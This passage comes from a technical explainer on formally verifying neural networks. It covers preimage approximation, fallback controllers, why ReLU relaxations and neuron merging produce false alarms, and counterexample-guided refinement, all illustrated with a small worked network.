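Preimage approximation gives up some of that speed for certainty. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs in the region that the network maps to those outputs, so the preimage of the acceptable outputs is the safe part of the region. An under-approximation of it contains only inputs proved safe. An over-approximation contains every safe input and possibly others, so any input outside it is proved to violate the property. Inputs in the over-approximation but not the under-approximation are undecided.

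*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both, extending the method of *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023). For each piece, it finds linear functions of the input that stay below or above the network's output. These can settle part of a piece, whereas an interval bound settles all of it or nothing. In the small network, no ReLU changes state over [0, 0.5] and y = x exactly, so the linear functions put the boundary for P2 at 0.4. Over [0.5, 1], y = 1 − x and the boundary is at 0.6. With these functions, four pieces of width 0.5 leave nothing undecided, while interval bounds at that width settle none of the region for P2. Larger networks are seldom linear over such wide pieces, so PREMAP still has to split them.

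PREMAP uses random samples to choose which piece to split and to estimate how much of the preimage it has covered. A poor sample can waste time or make the coverage estimate wrong, but it can't put an unsafe input into the under-approximation. The method is also "anytime", so one can stop it at any point and keep a valid result.

*Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses an enclosure of the possible outputs to shrink the input region to a set that provably contains every unsafe input. The inputs it removes are therefore proved safe, and the verifier only has to check the rest.

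Mosaic, the verifier Teuber and colleagues built to handle polynomial conditions, can list every violating region exactly. It approximates the polynomial conditions by linear ones and passes the simpler queries to a standard tool. When the tool returns a counterexample, Mosaic extends it to the surrounding region in which the network is linear, then checks that region against the original conditions by exact reasoning. Teuber and colleagues used it on networks for vertical collision avoidance, proving some scenarios safe and listing the counterexample regions in others.

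| Method | Result | Certain | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | Violation rate on a grid | The rate | Nothing |
| CountingProVe | Interval for the rate | Nothing | Both ends of the interval |
| ε-ProVe | Boxes listed as safe | Nothing | How much of each box is safe |
| PREMAP | Under- and over-approximation of the safe part | Both approximations | The estimated coverage |
| Mosaic | All violating regions | The regions | Nothing |
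| Li and colleagues | Range for the probability of safe behaviour | Both ends, for the assumed distribution | Nothing |

Recent work continues both approaches. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses provable under- and over-approximations. RF-ProVe (Marzari et al., 2025) gives statistical guarantees. It trains many shallow decision trees on sampled inputs, selects the boxes in which every sample has the desired output, and tests each box with fresh samples before accepting it.

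In this comparison, RF-ProVe was much faster than the error-free methods, but a small part of the volume it listed was wrong. On networks for vertical collision avoidance, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to describe the whole preimage. PREMAP covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds without error, and RF-ProVe covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with about 0.06% of its listed volume wrong. On the aerospace control benchmark, PREMAP reached 78.7% of the preimage after 656 seconds, short of the 90% target. RF-ProVe reached the target in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%.

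Those coverage figures are estimates from samples, and the coverage that the theorems guarantee can be far lower. Both ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe guarantee covering a fraction ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the true region, where d is the number of inputs, provided that the region consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the finest split. With five inputs, that is about 33% for k = 10 and less than half a percent for k = 3.

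### What engineers do with the remainder

The simplest response is to narrow the permitted inputs. If the verifier has proved P1 only for |x| up to 0.5, and the system does not need larger inputs, the designer can forbid them and rely on the proof. The system must then enforce the limit, for example with a range check in front of the network.

Sometimes the original region was too wide. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a talk on verifying aircraft components, Cong Liu of Collins Aerospace notes that engineers commonly define operating conditions by giving each input its own range. This treats the inputs as independent, although sensor readings on an aircraft are often strongly correlated, and a counterexample outside the real operating conditions is useless for certification. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which current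 verifiers can handle directly. The hull can be much smaller than the region those ranges define. If two inputs each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, the combinations that can occur fill only 19% of the square. But the hull depends on the data, so a rare but legitimate input may fall outside it.

The undecided inputs can also be tested. If 1,379 random inputs from the undecided half for P1 all pass, one can be 99.9% confident that less than 0.5% of that half, and so less than 0.25% of the whole region, violates the property. The proved half needs no tests, so although the combined claim is statistical, its uncertainty comes only from the undecided half.

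If there are few possible inputs, testing can settle the undecided regions. For example, if x comes from a sensor that reports steps of 0.01, only 48 of its 201 values fall in the pieces left undecided for P2 at width 0.0625, and running the network on those 48 values decides them all. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists two related techniques for simple systems: reducing the inputs to the values in the training data, and testing the range of operating conditions at high resolution.

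If neither is practical, a controller can check at each step whether the current input lies in a proved piece, use the network if it does, and otherwise switch to a simpler fallback method that engineers trust for other reasons. For P2 at width 0.0625, the fallback would have to cover the violating and undecided pieces, which make up 31.25% of the region, although violations occur in only 20%. Finer splitting reduces the fallback's share to about 28.1%. Teuber and colleagues suggest using Mosaic's list of unsafe regions to generate such fallback controllers or to retrain the network. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies the second idea during training, using approximate lists of unsafe regions to correct networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems.

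A fallback can work without a record of which inputs have been verified. In a collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, a neural network and a backup planner each proposed a manoeuvre. A separate monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the proposals and selected one. The trials included a deliberately defective network. Because the monitor checks the proposed manoeuvre, it can work even if a verifier has proved nothing about the current input, but it depends on accurate predictions of the aircraft's paths.

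Such arrangements matter most for large networks. In 2023, Cofer thought the most demanding certification levels were realistic only for small networks with a few numerical sensor inputs, and not yet for complex ones such as those that process camera images. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues examine a hypothetical camera-based system that uses neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the report, but it does not represent the agency's policy. Paul and colleagues argue that analysing a network in isolation is not enough for safety-critical use, and that its known properties have to be connected to the hazards of the whole aircraft. For an undecided region, this means establishing what the aircraft would do if the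 network's output there were wrong.

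## Violations that exist only in the model

Spurious violations arise in different ways depending on how the over-approximation differs from the network. Most tools keep the network's structure and relax its ReLUs. Others replace the network with a smaller one whose output is never lower than the original's.

### The triangle relaxation

Let z be the input of a ReLU and r its output, and suppose the verifier has computed bounds l and u with l ≤ z ≤ u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive, so in both cases there is nothing to relax. As Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, point out, a ReLU network therefore needs over-approximation only at its uncertain neurons, those with l < 0 < u. For these, the triangle relaxation replaces the ReLU with three linear constraints:

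- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ z
- r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two constraints keep r on or above the graph of the ReLU, and the third keeps it on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The points that satisfy all three form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides are the graph. The points in the interior and on the third side, apart from its endpoints, are input-output pairs that the ReLU cannot produce.

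This extra area equals −lu/2, which is positive because l is negative. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the network gives r = 0 but the constraints allow any r up to −lu/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, the area and this maximum height are both 0.5.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the triangle is the convex hull of the graph. Linear constraints on z and r alone therefore cannot remove any of the extra points without also removing points on the graph.

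### A false alarm on P1

In the small network, all four ReLUs are uncertain on [−1, 1]:

| ReLU | Range of its input | Lower constraints | Upper constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = ReLU(x) | −1 to 1 | a ≥ 0, a ≥ x | a ≤ (1 + x)/2 |
| b = ReLU(−x) | −1 to 1 | b ≥ 0, b ≥ −x | b ≤ (1 − x)/2 |
| c = ReLU(x − 0.5) | −1.5 to 0.5 | c ≥ 0, c ≥ x − 0.5 | c ≤ (1 + x)/4 |
| d = ReLU(−x − 0.5) | −1.5 to 0.5 | d ≥ 0, d ≥ −x − 0.5 | d ≤ (1 − x)/4 |

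For P1, the solver looks for values that satisfy these constraints and give y = a + b − 2c − 2d > 0.75. It can choose x = 0, a = b = 0.5 and c = d = 0. Every constraint holds and y = 1, so the relaxed problem is SAT. But the network's output at x = 0 is 0, and P1 is true. If the tool reports this violation, that report is a false positive.

In the relaxation, y is at most 1, because the upper constraints on a and b add up to a + b ≤ 1 for every x. This improves on the interval bound of 2 because the constraints preserve part of how a and b depend on x. At x = 1, for instance, they force b to be 0, whereas interval analysis allows b = 1.

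The relaxation loses the fact that a and b are never both positive in the network, because it treats them separately. Each triangle contains the value 0.5 at x = 0, so the solver can set both a and b to 0.5 there. Requiring a or b to be zero would lower the largest possible y to 0.75, which satisfies P1, but a set of linear constraints cannot express this either-or condition.

A single uncertain neuron can also cause a false alarm. Yang and colleagues give a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the outputs

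y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5).

The property to verify is that y₂ exceeds y₁. The second ReLU's input is always at least 0.5, so only the first ReLU can be either active or inactive. Yang and colleagues apply DeepPoly, a method that bounds each neuron above and below by one linear expression, and find a lower bound of −0.5 on y₂ − y₁. This bound comes from the corner (−1, −1), where the network gives y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.5. The linear bounds allow y₁ to be 1 there because x₁ − x₂ is 0, the middle of its range from −2 to 2. The true minimum of y₂ − y₁ is 0.5, so the property holds.

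### The same point on P2

As in the interval model, x = 0 is also a spurious counterexample to P2 (y is at most 0.4), although P2 is false.

The solver could instead have returned x = 0.5, which is a real violation. The relaxation allows y = 1 at every x between −0.5 and 0.5, so all of these inputs solve the relaxed problem equally well, and which one is returned depends only on the details of the solver.

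The relaxed model contains a violation of P2 for every x with |x| < 0.8, while the network violates P2 only for |x| between 0.4 and 0.6. Only a quarter of the inputs that violate P2 in the model also violate it in the network. For P1, the model has violations wherever |x| < 0.625, none of which occur in the network. Yang and colleagues call the violating part of a model a *spurious region* when it contains no true counterexample, as with P1.

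### Merging neurons into a smaller network

Relaxation leaves the number of neurons unchanged, whereas merging reduces it before verification starts. For a property that sets an upper limit on the output, UNSAT on the smaller network N̄ carries over to the original N if

N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every x in the region.

To guarantee this, Elboher and colleagues first sort the hidden neurons into "increasing" ones, which raise the output when their values rise, and "decreasing" ones, which lower it. If a neuron has mixed effects, they divide its outgoing weights among several copies so that each copy has a single effect. This can make the network up to four times larger before any merging starts. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler classification that at most doubles the network's size.

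Two increasing neurons in the same layer can then be merged. The new neuron takes the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection, the larger of their biases, and the sum of their outgoing weights. For decreasing neurons, it takes the smaller incoming weights and bias instead.

In an example by Liu, Xing and colleagues, the original network is

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1), v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2), y = 2v₁ + v₂.

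Merging v₁ and v₂ gives

v = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2), y = 3v.

When x₁ and x₂ are not negative, v is at least as large as both v₁ and v₂, so 3v is at least 2v₁ + v₂. At the input (1, 1), the original network outputs 5 and the merged network outputs 15.

Suppose both inputs range from 0 to 1 and the property is that y is at most 10. The original network satisfies this property, because its output reaches a maximum of 10 at (1, 0). The merged network's output exceeds 10 at (1, 1), so a verifier that analyzes the merged network finds a spurious counterexample.

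Liu, Xing and colleagues also use a second operation, Freeze, which replaces an increasing neuron with an upper bound on its value. Here v₁ is never above 2, and freezing it gives y = 4 + v₂. This model outputs 7 at (1, 1) and never exceeds 10 on the region, so the verifier answers UNSAT, and the proof also holds for the original network. Like the model that caused the false alarm, this one has one neuron fewer than the original.

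The merging rule requires incoming values that are not negative, because a larger weight on a negative value gives a smaller result. Elboher and colleagues mention this in an example where the incoming values are outputs of earlier ReLUs. But the first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which may be negative. In the small network, a and b are both increasing, and applying the rule to them directly replaces a + b with 2·ReLU(x). This is zero on [−1, 0], so the merged network never outputs more than 0 there. A verifier would return UNSAT for P2 on that half even though the real network outputs 0.5 at x = −0.5, and missing this violation is worse than raising a false alarm.

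Using t = x + 1 as the input repairs this, because t is never negative on the region. Then a = ReLU(t − 1) and b = ReLU(1 − t), and merging gives 2·ReLU(t + 1), which equals 2x + 4. The model is again an over-approximation, but it outputs 4 at x = 0, where the network outputs 0. The excess is this large because a and b have opposite weights. Elboher and colleagues therefore propose merging the pairs whose incoming weights differ least.

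Every merge can add to the excess. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which the original network outputs −6 at the input (3, 1), while a version with two merged pairs outputs 6. Undoing one merge lowers the output to 1.

Very small models are often too coarse. Elboher and colleagues tested their method on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 310 neurons each. They started from models with at most four neurons in each hidden layer, but by the time a model was accurate enough to settle the query, it had 269 neurons on average, only 13% fewer than the original.

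*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a newer scheme that groups neurons with similar bounds and passes an interval containing their values to the next layer. An UNSAT result carries over to the original network, whatever the sign of the inputs, because the interval contains the real values and the other neurons stay the same. In the small network, c and d both range from 0 to 0.5. Replacing them with that interval lets y be anything from |x| − 2 to |x|. This proves that y is at most 1 but not that it is at most 0.75.

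### The convex relaxation barrier

Many relaxation methods replace the triangle's two lower lines with a single line to reduce computation. Fast-Lin and DeepZ use a line parallel to the upper one, while CROWN and DeepPoly can choose its slope. For c and d in the small network, the parallel line has slope 1/4 and gives an upper bound of 1.5 on y. DeepPoly uses slope 0 here and gets a bound of 1, the same as the full triangle.

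Salman and colleagues studied methods that relax each layer's activation functions separately, using convex constraints over known ranges of the neurons' inputs. They proved that no such method can give a tighter bound than the one with the best possible constraints for each activation function. For a ReLU, these constraints form the triangle. Methods that solve the dual problem (an equivalent way to compute bounds by optimisation) have the same limit, called the *convex relaxation barrier*. In the small network, the barrier is at y = 1, so no method in the class can prove P1 without splitting the region.

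Salman and colleagues measured how far the barrier lies from the truth on real networks, which the theorem leaves open. They computed the optimal bounds exactly, which required solving a separate optimisation problem for every neuron and took more than 22 CPU-years. Their measure was the *robust error*, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unaltered or after a permitted change to the pixels. They also ran an exact solver with a limit of one hour per problem.

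The results below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column gives the share of test images on which the network is robust but the optimal relaxation cannot prove it.

| Training | Permitted change per pixel | Robust error, from exact solver | Upper bound from optimal relaxation | Robust but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | At least 12.9% |
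| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | At least 27.2% |
| To make relaxation bounds tight | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 2.8% |

A tool that returned "violated" after every failed proof would raise a false alarm on each image in the last column. The first two figures are minimums because the exact solver did not finish on every image.

The gap depends heavily on training and nearly disappears for the network trained with a relaxation in mind. The optimal relaxation improved only modestly on a method that needs much less computation, which had an upper bound of 35.1% for the ordinary network. Faster or better solvers for the same relaxation would therefore not have closed the gap.

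Salman and colleagues list three sources of the looseness. The relaxation uses a separate range for each neuron, which can lose correlations within a layer. Loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones. Every uncertain ReLU also adds its own error.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The barrier applies only to methods that relate a ReLU's output to its own weighted input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it while still treating one neuron at a time, with a fast algorithm that outperforms the best possible method behind the barrier. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use a similar device and illustrate it with a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1:

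max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The true maximum is 1. If r is the ReLU's output, the triangle relaxation only requires r ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 from above, so the network's output can reach 1.5 at (1, 1). The inequality r ≤ 1 − x₂ also holds throughout the region, and adding it lowers the upper bound to exactly 1. Unlike the triangle's constraints, it depends on x₂ itself and not only on the difference x₁ − x₂. Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Baader and colleagues that the triangle relaxation does not give exact bounds for any ReLU network computing this function.

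Multi-neuron relaxations go further by constraining the outputs of several ReLUs together, and their effect depends on which ReLUs are grouped. In the small network, pairing a with b changes nothing, even though it is the obvious choice because the false alarm on P1 gives both a positive value. The network has a = 0 and b = 1 at x = −1, and a = 1 and b = 0 at x = 1. The midpoint of these two real cases is x = 0 with a = b = 0.5, and any set of linear constraints that allows both cases must also allow their midpoint.

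The impossible part is the combination with c = d = 0. At x = −1 the network has d = 0.5, and at x = 1 it has c = 0.5, so the midpoint has c = d = 0.25 and y = 0. The spurious point takes a and b from the ends of the region and c and d from its centre. To exclude it, the constraints have to connect a with c and b with d. The strongest useful constraints for those pairs are

a − 2c ≤ (1 + x)/3 and b − 2d ≤ (1 − x)/3.

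Adding them gives y ≤ 2/3, which proves P1.

| Model of the small network | Largest y it allows | Proves P1? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | No |
| Upper line and parallel lower line | 1.5 | No |
| Triangle for each ReLU | 1 | No |
| Joint constraints on a and b, and on c and d | 1 | No |
| Joint constraints on a and c, and on b and d | 2/3 | Yes |
| Joint constraints on all four | 0.5 | Yes |

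Joint constraints take a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, add them only for a few selected neurons. They choose these neurons using the rules other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split on, since those rules already identify neurons with poor bounds. In their tests on fully connected MNIST networks, this version of Marabou solved 49% more queries than the basic version and took 17% less time. The tests covered only one type of network and property, so the gain may not be similar elsewhere.

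### Limits that remain

Joint constraints on all four ReLUs are exact in the small network because its output is a weighted sum of a single hidden layer. Mao and colleagues prove that this exactness is lost in deeper networks, even with the best possible joint constraints for every layer.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

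and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using further ReLUs. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The true minimum of the output is 1. A convex relaxation of the first layer has to include the midpoint, and when the later layers receive it, they output 0. A verifier that relies on this relaxation would therefore report a false alarm for the true property that the output is at least 0.5.

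Mao and colleagues make the error arbitrarily large by scaling up the output weights. Relaxing several layers together doesn't help unless the relaxation covers the whole network at once. If it covers any fixed share of the layers below 100%, such as 90%, inserting enough layers that only copy their input separates the two parts of the example again.

These theorems show that for every such relaxation there are networks with arbitrarily large errors, but not how large the errors are on the networks that people train. They also don't apply if one changes the network or splits its input region. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version for which joint constraints on each layer give exact bounds. However, their construction needs the exact minimum and maximum of the output, which is the answer the verifier is meant to find. Splitting the input region is the practical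 alternative, and is one way to refine false alarms.

The shape of the input region can add further looseness. The triangle uses a separate range for each neuron, and together these ranges form a box. A box fits poorly if the permitted changes form a ball, meaning that the sum of the squared pixel changes is limited. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

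*SDP-CROWN* (2025) adds constraints that describe the ball. For a single layer of ReLUs whose inputs form a ball centred at zero, the paper proves that its relaxation is exact and improves on ordinary bound propagation by at most a factor of √n. But in a deeper network, each layer's weights stretch and rotate the ball, and the method has to enclose the result in a simpler shape.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the remaining error into two parts. *Geometric loss* comes from enclosing the possible inputs of a layer's ReLUs in a larger set, and *functional loss* comes from choosing poor linear bounds over that set. In the small network, the four ReLU inputs are x, −x, x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5. As x varies, they trace a line segment in four dimensions, but bounding each input separately encloses that segment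 in a four-dimensional box. Over the segment, the constant 0.5 is a valid upper bound on y, so the rise from 0.5 to the triangle's bound of 1 is geometric loss.

Chiu and colleagues' method reduces this loss by keeping the stretched and rotated shape instead of enclosing it, and adjusting the linear bounds to match. They tested it on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs), none of them trained to limit how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input. Verified accuracy, the share of test images for which the verifier proves that every permitted change leaves the label correct, improved by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods. Many of the earlier failed proofs on these networks therefore came from the model rather than the networks.

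## Removing false alarms by refinement

A spurious counterexample means that the formal model is too coarse for at least one input. The usual remedy is to make the model somewhat more precise and run the verifier again. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) repeats these two steps in a loop. Clarke and colleagues introduced it in 2000 for model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software designs, and several neural-network verifiers now use some form of it.

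### The loop

1. Build a coarse over-approximation of the network.
2. Check whether the model violates the property anywhere in the region.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, stop, because the property also holds for the network.
4. If the answer is SAT, replay the counterexample. If the violation occurs, stop and report it.
5. If the counterexample is spurious, use it to choose which part of the model to make more precise, then go back to step 2.

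As long as every refined model still over-approximates the network, an UNSAT answer in any round also holds for the network. A SAT answer can be trusted because the loop reports only violations that replay has confirmed. However, the loop may never finish. Each refinement should therefore exclude the counterexample that prompted it, or the solver could return the same point again.

### The first use on neural networks

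In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella applied a loop of this kind to a network that predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls their work the seminal contribution to the field. The network had three hidden neurons with sigmoid activations, and all 141 training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. They wanted to check whether its predictions always stayed within a given limit.

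The tool NeVer covered the sigmoid curve with boxes, initially 0.5 wide, and divided the width by 1.1 after every spurious counterexample. With a limit of 0.35 metres, it found a real violation in the eighth round, and with 0.55 metres, in the twelfth. It proved the property for 0.575 metres in the eleventh round, when the boxes were about 0.19 wide, and for 0.6 metres in the first round, without refinement. No run took more than seven seconds.

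Starting with a precise model would have been far slower. For a limit of 0.65 metres, the solver gave the same answer at all three box widths tested, but it took 0.13 seconds with boxes 0.5 wide, 30 seconds with boxes 0.05 wide, and about 27 hours with boxes 0.005 wide.

A spurious counterexample triggered refinement in NeVer but did not determine where to refine, so NeVer shrank every box by the same factor. Pulina and Tacchella therefore call their method counterexample-*triggered* rather than counterexample-guided.

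They also added the spurious counterexamples to the training data and retrained the network inside the verification loop. This produced a network whose predictions provably stayed within 0.45 metres. The proof does not apply to the original network, whose predictions do exceed 0.45 metres. A commentary, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), doubts that repeated retraining would be practical for networks that take long to train, but considers the verification loop useful without retraining.

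### Splitting on a neuron

The triangle relaxation of the small network raises a false alarm on P1 (y is at most 0.75) at x = 0, where it sets a = b = 0.5 and c = d = 0. Replaying this input through the network gives y = 0, with a and b equal to zero and c and d the same as in the relaxation. This suggests refining a or b.

The input of neuron a is x, so splitting on its sign gives one subproblem with x ≥ 0 and another with x ≤ 0. In the first, a = x, while b and d are zero because their inputs are never positive. Only c remains uncertain, and the relaxation requires c ≥ 0 and c ≥ x − 0.5. The output y = x − 2c is then at most 0.5, which it reaches at x = 0.5. By symmetry, the second subproblem has the same maximum. One split therefore lowers the relaxed maximum from 1 to 0.5, which proves P1.

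Part of this gain comes from recomputing the bounds of the other neurons. If the verifier fixed a but kept the old triangle for b, the maximum would be 0.75 on each half, which is only just low enough.

The same split also settles P2 (y is at most 0.4), which is false. The refined model violates P2 only where |x| is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network violates it there too, so replay will now confirm any violating input the solver returns.

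Splitting on c instead, which separates the inputs above 0.5 from those below, would have been a worse choice. On the upper piece, every neuron is fixed and y = 1 − x, so P1 holds. On the lower piece, from −1 to 0.5, a and b are still uncertain. The relaxation allows y to reach 5/6 (about 0.83) at x = −0.5, where the network outputs 0.5. This is another false alarm, so the verifier has to split again.

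Repeated splitting of this kind is called branch and bound. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version for ReLU networks. It computes a bound for a subproblem and, if the bound fails to prove the property, replays the counterexample on the network. If the counterexample is spurious, a preset rule picks the next neuron to split. In this version, the rule uses the earlier splits but not the counterexample, so the counterexample again triggers the refinement without guiding it.

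### Which subproblem to explore first

Branch and bound also has to choose which open subproblem to work on next. The standard version takes them in the order it created them. The order matters little if the property holds, because a proof has to cover every subproblem. But if the property fails, one confirmed violation ends the search, so starting with the subproblems that seem most likely to contain one can save a lot of time.

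Zhang and colleagues built a tool called Oliva on this idea. It gives each open subproblem a score between 0 and 1,

½ × (number of splits so far ÷ number of ReLUs) + ½ × (shortfall of the bound ÷ largest shortfall).

The shortfall is the amount by which the bound fails to prove the property. The first term of the score favours subproblems with many splits because their relaxations contain less error, so any alarm that remains is more likely to be real. One version of Oliva always picks the subproblem with the highest score. The other sometimes picks at random, especially early on, in case the scores are misleading.

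The 2025 experiments used 690 robustness queries on two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The baseline was branch and bound with the same relaxation and the same rule for choosing neurons as Oliva, so only the order of exploring subproblems differed. The baseline settled 276 queries, the greedy version of Oliva 539, and the partly random version 510. Two established verifiers, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, settled 307 and 343, but they also compute bounds differently, so order alone does not explain the gaps between them and Oliva.

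The greedy version of Oliva was at most about 81 times as fast as the baseline, with a median speed-up of 2.2 times and a mean of 7.3. On the two MNIST networks, the medians were 1.04 and 1.10. On one query, Oliva took about 50 times as long as the baseline. The gains came from violated properties, and Oliva was about as fast as the baseline on properties that held.

### Restoring merged neurons

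When the model is a smaller network with merged neurons, refinement undoes some of the merges. NARv, a tool by Liu, Xing and colleagues, does this and can also restore neurons it had replaced with constants. In their two-neuron example, undoing the single merge brings back the original network, but in a larger network the tool has many merges to choose from.

NARv records which merges depend on which, and undoes a merge only if no remaining merge depends on it. The order matters because merging two neurons in one layer changes the weights that a later merge in the next layer combines, so the same merges in a different order can produce a different network. Undoing them in the wrong order could leave a network that no longer over-approximates the original, and an UNSAT result for it would not prove that the property holds for the original.

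The refinement procedure uses the spurious counterexample to choose which of the permitted steps to undo, picking the one that seems to cause the most error at that input. For a neuron replaced with a constant, it compares the constant with the neuron's true value at the input. For a merged neuron, it compares the merged value with the sum of the original neurons' values. It keeps undoing steps until the model no longer violates the property at that input.

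NARv passes each model to an exact verifier, so any false alarm must come from the merged or frozen neurons. In 2022, Liu, Xing and colleagues compared NARv with the exact verifier Marabou alone on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They ran 25 robustness queries for each size of permitted change, with a limit of ten hours per query. The average times count unfinished queries as ten hours.

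| Permitted change per pixel | Solved by Marabou alone | Average time | Solved by NARv with Marabou | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 | 60 s | 25 | 100 s |
| 0.03 | 22 | 7,085 s | 25 | 972 s |
| 0.04 | 15 | 17,063 s | 25 | 2,458 s |
| 0.05 | 7 | 28,465 s | 20 | 8,057 s |

NARv took longer than Marabou alone on the easiest queries but helped greatly on the harder ones. For a CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, NARv solved seven of the 12 queries at each of the two largest permitted changes, while Marabou alone solved none. With another exact verifier, Planet, NARv reduced the average time on the MNIST queries by 54% to 78%, although Planet alone also solved them all.

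The earlier method of Elboher and colleagues also refines merged networks using spurious counterexamples. On 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries with the largest permitted change tested, NARv solved 886 within an hour each, while two versions of the earlier method solved 327 and 233. Across all the sizes of change tested, the earlier method's models had on average between 684 and 887 hidden neurons when it settled a query, compared with 300 in the original networks, because its preparation step had added more neurons than the remaining merges removed.

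### Tightening bounds around the spurious outputs

DeepSRGR, a tool by Yang and colleagues, refines without splitting or restoring anything. It first computes bounds with DeepPoly. If these fail to prove the property, it extends the model's constraints with the condition that the property is violated. It then uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest values that each input and uncertain neuron can have under these constraints. Any real violation must lie within the new ranges, so DeepPoly can run again on those ranges alone. If no violation remains possible, the property holds.

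In the small network, the triangle relaxation allows y to reach 0.75 only if |x| is at most 0.625. The tool can therefore shrink the range of x from [−1, 1] to [−0.625, 0.625]. With triangles drawn for this narrower range, a + b is at most 0.625, and so is y. This contradicts the assumption that y reaches 0.75, so P1 holds. In Yang and colleagues' example, DeepPoly gave a lower bound of −0.5 on a difference that should be positive. One round of refinement raises the bound to 0.25, which proves the property.

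The constraints passed to the linear program affect how much the range of x shrinks. With DeepPoly's single lower lines, the model of the small network allows y = 1 even at x = 1, so the range would not shrink at all. Yang and colleagues used the full triangle in the linear program in their experiments.

A 2020 study tested DeepSRGR on four MNIST networks with three to nine hidden layers, running 50 queries on each. The permitted input changes were chosen to make verification difficult. DeepPoly alone proved 72 of the 200 properties, and DeepSRGR proved 127. DeepSRGR was slow, averaging between 13 minutes and two and a half hours per query depending on the network, and one query took 17 hours.

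DeepSRGR stopped after five rounds and returned "unknown" if it had no proof. For one network, Yang and colleagues tried raising the limit on the 15 properties left unproved. DeepSRGR proved two more with 20 rounds, and no others with 50. In the cases still unresolved after 50 rounds, the extra rounds achieved almost nothing because no further neurons became fixed after the ninth round.

| Refinement | What becomes more precise | Role of the failed proof | If refinement continues |
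|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron splitting | One ReLU in each subproblem | Triggers the split; a separate rule picks the neuron | Every subproblem becomes linear |
| Restoring neurons | The network's structure | The spurious input picks the step | The original network returns |
| Tightening bounds | The ranges of inputs and uncertain neurons | All the model's violations together limit the ranges | Progress can stall |

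### When the loop must end

For a ReLU network in exact arithmetic, neuron splitting always ends, because each split fixes one more ReLU and there are only finitely many. Once every ReLU in a subproblem is fixed, the network is linear there and the model is exact, so any violation left in the model is also a violation in the network. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to prove that branch and bound is complete.

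The guarantee has little practical value for large networks because the number of possible subproblems grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The smallest network in the experiments has 512 ReLUs, which allow more than 10¹⁵⁴ fully split subproblems.

Refinement that restores merged neurons also terminates, because a model contains only finitely many merges and constants. In the worst case, the tool undoes them all and the exact verifier has to solve the original query.

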